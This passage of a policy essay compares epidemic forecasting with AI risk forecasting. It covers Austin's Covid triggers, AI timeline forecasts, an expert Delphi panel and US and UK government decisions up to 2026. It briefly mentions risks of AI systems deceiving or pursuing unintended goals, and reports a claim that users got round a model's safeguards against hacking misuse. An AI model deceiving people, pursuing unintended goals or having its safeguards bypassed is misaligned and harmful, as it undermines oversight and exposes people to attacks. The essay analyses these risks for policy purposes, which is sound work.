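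Wording also affects a forecaster's reputation. In that experiment and a smaller one before it, participants imagined following a financial adviser's forecast and then learned what the shares had done. When the adviser had given a low probability, he kept more credibility after a price rise if he had used a number, but earned more credibility when the price did not rise if he had said "unlikely". The wording made no difference for high probabilities. It probably mattered for low ones because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas "a 25% chance" leaves the listener to decide.

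If the pattern holds for smaller probabilities, it gives people who forecast rare disasters an incentive to use words instead of numbers. In most years the disaster does not happen, so "unlikely" would usually earn them more credit than "5%". But a minister needs a number to compare the risk with the cost of acting.

### Charts that officials understood

Officials' preferences can help explain why some forecasts never inform a decision. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2024), in *Visual preferences for communicating in crises*, asked officials, advisers and modellers in 13 countries which charts had been helpful during the pandemic. Most wanted a simple line chart with past data on the left and the projection on the right. Several teams added a horizontal line for the number of intensive care beds, the kind of comparison with capacity that had influenced British ministers in March 2020. Australian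 forecasters also gave the probability of crossing such a line, which the cost-loss rule requires.

Familiar quantities worked better than technical ones. Officials in Uganda and Britain found the doubling time of cases easier to grasp than the reproduction number, which required them to remember that an epidemic grows when the number is above one. In Canada, curves that ran off the top of the chart initially made officials doubt the modelling.

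Interviewees found uncertainty the hardest thing to show. Many modellers stopped drawing a central line because officials fixated on its exact values. New Zealand's modellers settled on drawing 10 to 15 possible curves after advisers complained about "crayon diagrams", charts with ranges so wide they could have been drawn with a crayon. South Korea's modellers instead moved to a single best estimate, because when they showed several during the previous wave, Delta, the response was "We are going up or going down?"

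Officials may too readily believe the charts they like. One interviewee worried that non-modellers find it very hard not to believe coloured, moving maps. Hadley and colleagues report few links between a particular chart and a decision. The clearest is from Kenya, where modellers showed the health ministry a chart comparing the country's testing with the World Health Organization's thresholds. Interviewees said the chart helped win resources for more tests.

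### Why Austin's triggers did not always hold

The forecasts and findings that changed decisions mostly reached bodies that already had a choice to make and the power to make it. The vaccine committee had to say who should get boosters, the UN fund had set money aside, and Brazilian mayors could send letters on their own authority. The consequences of choosing wrongly were also fairly small. It probably helped when officials had a say in the question. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response* praises Austin's modellers for fitting their results to what city officials said they needed. But people seldom write papers about forecasts that changed nothing, so some of those forecasts may have had the same features.

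Austin had modellers, and its officials had helped to set its Covid-19 thresholds, but the city still departed from them in the summer of 2020. On 30 June it was averaging 55 hospital admissions a day, and the average was climbing towards 70, the threshold for Stage 5. That day the city changed the threshold to a value between 70 and 123, depending on how fast admissions were rising, as Pagano (2020) reported in *City revises Covid-19 guidelines chart*.

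A week later the average jumped from 64.6 to 74.9, partly because hospitals had corrected an undercount. The mayor, Steve Adler, told the TV station KVUE that the city would enter Stage 5 only when Mark Escott, its health authority, said so. The Austin Monitor (2020) pointed out that advice to close all but essential businesses would have clashed with orders from the state's governor, Greg Abbott. On 14 July, with the average at 69.6, Escott said the county was still in Stage 4, according to Community Impact (2020).

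Fox and colleagues, including Adler and Escott, later wrote that the city had been in Stage 5 from 26 June to 26 July. Reports from the time contradict this, so even the people who run a trigger can be wrong about whether they followed it.

Waiting did no obvious harm, because admissions fell from the middle of July. Texas had closed bars on 26 June and introduced a mask order on 3 July, which gave the city some reason to think that an earlier threshold was now too strict. But officials who were merely hoping for the best would also have moved the threshold. If officials can move a threshold as the number approaches it, it gives little protection against wishful thinking, and triggers for AI could have the same weakness.

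Austin kept its discretion over when to move to Stage 5 of its COVID-19 risk levels. By August 2021 the threshold was a range of 50 to 90 hospital admissions a day. Officials announced the move after several days above 50, according to CultureMap Austin's *Austin officially moves back to Stage 5 risk level for COVID-19*. The city said it had also considered the share of tests coming back positive, the doubling time of cases and the number of patients in intensive care.

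In the winter, the state overrode the city. Stage 5 gave Austin's officials no new powers, because the chart that set out the stages, the City of Austin's *COVID-19* (2020), offered only "recommendations". When the stage began on 23 December, officials urged people to avoid gatherings and advised businesses to switch to deliveries and collection, according to Sullivan's *Amidst COVID-19 Surge, Austin-Travis County Moves to Stage 5 Restrictions* (2020). Six days later, Adler and the head of the county government ordered restaurants to serve only takeaway food between 10.30pm and 6am over the New Year.

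Abbott and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, urged restaurants to stay open despite the orders. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that the Texas Supreme Court blocked the orders on 1 January. The state's lawyers had argued that the orders conflicted with one from Abbott that barred local officials from setting stricter rules.

Restaurants in Austin did face new limits nine days later, because of a different trigger. Another of Abbott's orders restricted restaurant capacity and non-urgent surgery wherever Covid patients had made up more than 15% of hospital patients for seven days in a row. Austin's region passed that threshold on 10 January, two days before intensive care use peaked. The state's trigger was later and cruder than the city's, but the governor had set it and could enforce it.

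## How far are AI risk forecasts like epidemic forecasts?

Austin could tie its alerts to hospital admissions because modellers had checked what a rise in admissions meant for intensive care six days later. Nobody has found a measurement of AI that predicts harm as reliably. AI risk forecasters rely instead on researchers' opinions, trends in what AI systems can do, and scenarios for the next few years.

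Many AI forecasts give a date by which AI will be able to do something, such as replace a company's programmers. They aren't risk forecasts, because they don't estimate how likely that is to hurt anyone.

### How people forecast AI

The simplest forecasting method is to ask researchers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the estimated date was 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found no more recent survey of that size.

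Other forecasters work on public platforms or in tournaments. On the platform Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament directly on harm from AI. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report the tournament figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They regard the tournament as the best exercise of its kind but don't believe its results.

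A third method is to extend a trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human professionals. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and in December 2025 METR put it at nearly five hours for one new model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) thought the recent doubling time was closer to four months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Going from five hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes between eight and nine doublings, which is about five years at the slower rate and under three at the faster one. The CDC's Ebola projection was similarly sensitive to its doubling time.

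Some forecasters write a story, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues did in *AI 2027* (2025). In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon have systems far more capable than any human. It has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down. The team wrote it one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started again. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. A forecaster might, for example, give 10% to 2026 or earlier, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Many readers took the title for a prediction, and in November 2025 the team added a note to correct them, much as Liam Donaldson had to explain that the figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths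 was not a forecast.

They have revised their dates several times since. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for AGI to about 2030. In April 2026 he brought forward his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

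The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so epidemic modellers would call it a projection. The same post urges companies to pause or slow development, and if they do, the forecast date will probably turn out wrong.

### The Delphi study

Among AI risk forecasts, those from expert panels come closest to the advice that committees gave ministers on Covid. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

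Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or unquantifiable damage on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

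They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Without new measures, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five. It was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for the concentration of power. It did not fall below 5% for any risk.

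| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Companies or states racing to build AI | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the definition of catastrophe covers very different events. One expert's 12% could refer to a very expensive run of cyberattacks and another's to an engineered plague. If a government would spend $10 million to prevent one death, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They also warn against combining the risks. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least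 one catastrophe would be 85%, but the risks overlap and would probably occur together, so the real figure must be lower.

The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some members nominated themselves, and all rated their own specialities. In long-range forecasting, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their experts had no record as forecasters.

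### Five differences from epidemic models

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting to modelling for pandemic preparedness, where the stakes are high and disasters are too rare to provide regular feedback. This is a fairer comparison than one with SPI-M's work in March 2020, when the virus had already arrived. But AI forecasters are still worse off than pandemic planners.

**Mechanism.** Epidemic modellers know how one infection leads to another, and can measure the rate within weeks. The nearest equivalent in AI is a family of models based on compute, the processing power used to train AI. One influential version estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as a human brain performs. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the predicted date by decades. Forecasters who extend METR's trend have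 a similar problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear what task length would amount to replacing programmers, or whether any would.

More compute reliably improves AI models' scores, so their capabilities are partly predictable. Harm is much harder to predict because it depends on what companies release, what attackers attempt and how governments respond. AI risk forecasts therefore depend almost entirely on predicting human behaviour, which was also what epidemic modellers found hardest. When England reopened in July 2021, for example, people mixed less than expected.

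SPI-M's modellers could compare their projections with hospital admissions every week, and AI forecasters can do something similar for short-term predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events. They had predicted that AI models would score 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. They had also predicted that OpenAI would earn $18 billion a year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

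This is good practice, and few epidemic modellers have published anything so candid about themselves. But skill at forecasting test scores is weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. AGI has happened at most once, and by most definitions has not happened yet, so nobody has a record of predicting it either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from the non-experts'.

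The Delphi panel's figures are easier to check than most because the five-year period they cover ends in 2030. If no catastrophe has occurred by then, that will be evidence against the figures, but only weak evidence if the risks are closely linked or governments have acted in the meantime.

A hospital admission means roughly the same thing to a modeller and a minister, but AI forecasts depend on how the milestone is defined. In the 2023 survey, the same researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may be real, because businesses can be slow to adopt machines that already work. But people also respond to wording, and different phrasings of a single definition moved the dates by ten to 15 years. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040,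 but the question only required good results in graduate exams. Because the bar was so low, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it useless to governments.

Sarma and colleagues suggest asking whether a forecast is about when a capability first exists, when it comes into wide use, or when it changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, but a minister who hears both will probably think they disagree.

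Covid modellers had reputations at stake but did not profit from the virus. In AI, the companies that build the systems also hold the best evidence about them, including how much of their own research AI now does. These companies have reasons to sound confident about progress, since investors reward it. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms spending most on AI also predict the earliest dates for AI milestones, so their spending is not independent evidence for their predictions. They also report that OpenAI paid for a mathematics test for AI models and had access to most of the problems, and that the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced its model's score.

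Outsiders cannot ignore the insiders, who know the most. The November 2026 revision relied on METR's estimate of what was happening inside one company, and partly on the company's own charts. Even RAND's review has some connection to the industry. Its researchers disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which people then checked and revised. Officials already look for the interests behind a warning, and they will usually find some behind warnings about AI.

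The American vaccine projections compared the options open to officials, but AI forecasters seldom do this. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker learns little from a 20% chance of some event if she cannot see how her choices would change it. They recommend forecasts of what would happen if she took a particular action.

The Delphi study is a partial exception, since it gives an estimate for each risk with and without mitigations. For dangerous capabilities, the two differ by nearly ten percentage points. Measures that achieved that reduction would be worth nearly $10 billion even if the loss were only $100 billion, the smallest that counts as catastrophic. But it is unclear what those measures are, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly and did not ask which would work or what they would cost. They accept that the experts may have imagined different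 policies.

### Can probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, think governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. They begin by considering how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or on a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of AI, and no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The extinction of other species and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent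 machines or lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that without either basis, the number is a guess, and the guesses vary widely. In the tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and the least worried quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't show whether her estimates of very small risks are accurate. In their example, two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. He would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, yet his scores on ordinary questions would be almost as good as the other forecaster's. Telling them apart would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

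They also expect the forecasts to err on the high side. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities has a reason to report the high end.

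Their last reason is that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them an explanation they could accept, and a forecaster's estimate that the risk is 10% is not one. Banning companies from publishing their models, for example, would place a heavy burden on some people because of other people's intuitions.

I find the point about track records persuasive for tiny probabilities, but much less so for the Delphi panel, whose estimates were mostly above 10% for events within five years. If forecasters exaggerate that much, we will find out fairly soon. The legitimacy argument holds even if the estimates are right.

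Defenders of numerical AI risk forecasts have three main replies. One is that governments already prepare for risks without knowing precisely how likely they are, as British planners do for a pandemic and American planners do for a war over Taiwan. This answers only part of the objection. British planners can base estimates on several pandemics in the past century, and although few wars resemble one over Taiwan, wars between states are at least familiar. But the examples do show that governments do not normally wait for the kind of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, and that in defence they would think it reckless to do so.

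Another reply is that a rough probability can be good enough for the cost-loss rule. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and one expert puts its probability at 0.4% and another at 3%. A measure that cut the probability by a fifth would be worth $8 billion on the first estimate and $60 billion on the second. Both experts would support the measure if it cost $2 billion and reject it if it cost $100 billion. They would disagree only if it cost between $8 billion and $60 billion. So an official can sometimes use an estimate that is wrong by a factor of seven, but not one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, which is the possibility that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. The figure of a fifth is also as much a guess as the probabilities.

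Sarma and colleagues offer the third reply, that planners need plausible scenarios more than precise probabilities. Defence ministries prepare for contingencies that could happen, would matter and would be hard to handle, without settling how likely each one is. This is a good way to choose what to rehearse, but many disasters are plausible, so plausibility alone is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend or whom to restrict.

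The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as scores on realistic tests or effects on jobs, and favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. They object to restrictions on AI development, the policies whose justification depends most on the risk estimate. But they also claim that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

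Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent work moves the argument towards evidence that both sides could use. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, is the most neglected defence. Stronger defences, unlike a ban on powerful models, can be justified without a high probability of catastrophe.

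Kapoor and colleagues published that essay on the same day that Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027, and both groups wrote about AI automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues want to test this with long, untidy research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI improves fast, and open-ended ones. Lifland and colleagues think the speed-up inside companies is already large enough to extrapolate from. Evidence on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended research could change minds on both sides, and it may arrive within a year or two.

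Governments may have to act on AI risks before the evidence is clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that turn out not to work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The scientists face the problem too, as AI was changing so fast that after publishing their first report in January 2025, they had to issue two updates before the end of the year.

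In March 2020 British ministers could at least have known roughly how much harm waiting would do, because modellers could estimate how fast infections were growing. If METR's doubling time is four months, AI will be able to handle tasks eight times as long after a year's wait. Nobody knows how much more harm that implies. It might be none, or enough to turn a risk that governments can manage into one they cannot.

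### Which lessons from epidemics apply

The findings about how officials react to forecasts should apply to AI, because the officials are much the same people. Ministers who mistook a worst case for a prediction will make the same mistake with a scenario named after a year, such as *AI 2027*. Officials will trust forecasters they know and question the motives of the others. They will also notice revisions. A minister who had followed Kokotajlo since April 2025 would have seen his forecast move from 2027 to about 2030 and back to 2027. Sarma and colleagues rightly regard such changes as a healthy response to evidence, but the central bank experiments suggest that officials may be less forgiving. AI forecasters should publish their reasons and their past mistakes with each new date, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues have begun to do.

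Officials probably have even less incentive to prevent an AI disaster than to repair a levee. Voters remember floods but have never seen an AI disaster, so they will give less credit for preventing one. This lack of experience may be the best argument for writing scenarios. Nobody can describe an AI disaster from memory, as Theodore Cooper's father described the 1918 flu, so officials may need a detailed story to picture one. But a vivid story is persuasive whether or not it is likely.

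Disagreement among experts is a larger obstacle for AI forecasts than it was for Covid forecasts. British modellers could reach a common view because their models addressed the same question and drew on the same data. A common view on the risk of human extinction from AI would have to cover estimates from near zero to 12%, so an official could use it to support whatever she already believed. Forecasters would help her more by saying what evidence would change their minds.

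The findings about what worked in a forecast apply much less well to AI. British ministers acted when they saw projected patient numbers compared with the number of hospital beds, and AI risk has no agreed equivalent of hospital capacity. Comparisons between vaccine policies stayed useful when the projections were wrong because researchers had measured the vaccines' effects. Few measures against AI catastrophe have similar evidence, so comparisons between them would be subject to uncertainty about their effects as well as all the uncertainty in the forecast.

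Short-range forecasts of AI capabilities are the exception, because forecasters can check them within months and the forecasts bear on practical decisions, such as how soon to strengthen a hospital's defences against AI-assisted hacking. An official could reasonably treat these forecasts as she treated SPI-M's medium-term projections. She could treat a probability of catastrophe more like an entry in the national risk register, as a reason to prepare and to look for cheap precautions.

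## What has moved governments to act on AI?

Governments have made several major decisions about AI since 2023, although forecasters still disagree about how dangerous it is. A popular explanation is that officials respond to demonstrations rather than forecasts. On this view, a minister who ignores a 3% chance of extinction will act once someone demonstrates that an AI model can break into a computer network. The table lists the main decisions, the reason officials put on record for each, and what probably prompted it.

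| Decision | Reason on record | Probable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Britain hosts a summit on AI safety, November 2023 | Frontier models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm | Expert warnings, soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | The bill judged models by size and lacked an empirical basis | Doubts about the bill, and lobbying |
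| California enacts SB 53, September 2025 | Experts had recommended more transparency | The experts' report, and a cheaper bill |
| US president orders a scheme for early government access to frontier models, June 2026 | Advanced AI raises new national security issues | The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview |
| US Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Foreign military intelligence might use them | A report from Amazon, and distrust of Anthropic |
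| OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A government request, with no published reason | Probably the same worry about hacking |
| EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI, July 2026 | Technical standards were late | Late standards, and pressure from business |

### The warnings of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories wanted the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was a warning but barely a forecast, since it gave no date and no probability that could be used in the cost-loss rule.

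Eight days later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that the country would host the first international summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the statement, crediting an expert warning about AI more openly than most leaders have, but he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk.

The statement can't explain the money Britain committed to AI, because the government had promised it earlier. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, partly so that Britain would have such systems of its own. In June Sunak chose the investor Ian Hogarth to run it. Two months earlier Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race towards "God-like AI". The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on testing models for dangerous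 abilities, probably because of that spring's warnings.

The warnings also came when people could see the technology for themselves. Researchers had been writing about extinction from AI for at least a decade without prompting a summit, but by 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT. Even then, no government imposed a pause after an open letter in March asked companies to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The warnings seem to have worked only once people's experience of AI had made them believable, and only for a decision that required little of governments.

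The summit met at Bletchley Park in November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the dangers of frontier models but accepted no limits on building them. They also commissioned a scientific report on those dangers. Its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute to give governments more specific forecasts. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent body, now called the AI Security Institute.

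President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he cited both existing and predicted harms as reasons for it, including fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and risks to national security. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and found more to worry about. If the film did add to his concern, it did so much as a written scenario might, by making a danger easy to picture.

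Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, although the evidence about AI had not changed that day.

### California asks for better evidence

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill intended to prevent catastrophes that AI might cause. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. No AI model had yet caused harm on that scale, so the case for the bill rested on forecasts.

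Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest models, when a small one in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous, and that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis is close to a forecast, so at least on paper Newsom was asking for a better forecast rather than rejecting forecasts altogether.

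His message isn't a reliable guide to his motives, because a governor who only wanted to protect his state's most valuable industry could have written the same words. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill.

Newsom did ask for evidence, though. The same month, he invited three academics and policy experts to lead a study, which was published in June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, and did not try to settle the question. They argued that policymakers should count predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. They took no position on any bill, but suggested measures such as making companies publish more about their models, protecting whistleblowers,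 letting outsiders test models and setting up a system for reporting incidents.

The report appealed both to people who offer probabilities of doom and to people who distrust them. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, later wrote *The missing quadrant* with Kapoor and Narayanan, and Narayanan was among the experts who reviewed the report in draft. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of Californians felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% felt optimistic or excited, so the governor had no clear public mandate.

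On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise the alarm. The legislature drew on the group's report in the law's opening findings, so the path from the governor's request to the experts' advice to the statute is unusually well documented. This is good evidence that California listened to experts, but the legislature used their advice about what to do, not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was.

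Newsom may have held the same view of the risk when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 as when he signed SB 53 in 2025. If SB 1047 would have cost ten times as much as SB 53 and prevented twice as much of the harm, then under the cost-loss rule the probability of catastrophe would have to be five times as high to justify it as to justify SB 53. SB 53 also met less resistance from industry, and Anthropic endorsed it.

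### Washington and the hacking models

Commentators with different politics agree that the Trump administration is licensing AI models in practice, meaning that companies need permission even though the law doesn't require it. In October 2026, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress wrote about this "de facto" licensing for the legal website Lawfare. His article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), pointed out that officials had still not published their framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), written for the Foundation for American Innovation by Dean Ball, who had advised the same White House on AI, reaches a similar conclusion.

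The administration had started from the opposite position. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke against heavy regulation, and the United States did not join the more than 60 countries that signed a declaration on responsible AI (Fortune, 2025).

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software. The company made this decision, not the government. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. The trend therefore pointed to such a model by about November. No published document shows that American officials had been preparing for one.

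They then spent two months arguing about what to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent privately thought the work was going too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). TechCentral.ie reported that he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted companies to show new models to the government first, while Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth worried most about China getting them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former adviser on AI, feared that voluntary reviews would become compulsory. Tech Policy Press describes the dispute as between people who saw Mythos as a national security emergency and people who saw it as a competitive asset to protect.

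Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had lobbied him against it. Trump said he cancelled because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

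Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, and the final version gave it 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note to clients, Vance's former counsel Sean Cooksey called this "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the rest had changed little. Lobbying delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the preview, but did not stop the order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues instead that people who want faster AI development still dominate policy.

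Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions neither Mythos nor any forecast, only that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". But the measures in it suggest that he was responding to Mythos. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would share newly found software flaws. They had 60 days to devise secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered". Developers could then volunteer those models for early inspection.

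Trump's order defines a "covered" model solely by its hacking ability. The order would not apply to a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon unless the model could also hack. It also doesn't address concentration of power or AI systems pursuing unintended goals, which the Delphi panel put among the risks most likely to end in catastrophe. An administration responding to the forecasts would have written a broader order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same narrowing, from the safety of AI systems themselves under Biden to protection against attacks under Trump.

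Trump also stated in the order that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later his administration used a different law to take two models off the market.

### The June export controls

Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, on 9 June. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards. At 5.21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. It complied by switching both models off for everyone.

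The official reason for the ban was rivalry between states. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain what those services would use the models for, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and his ban also covered citizens of allied countries. One of the legal powers he relied on had never been used before. Export rules had traditionally applied to goods and technology that a company hands over, whereas someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model.

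A demonstration prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the technique, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

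Personal hostility may also have played a part. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A senior official told reporters that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the news site Transformer found it hard to tell concern about safety from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

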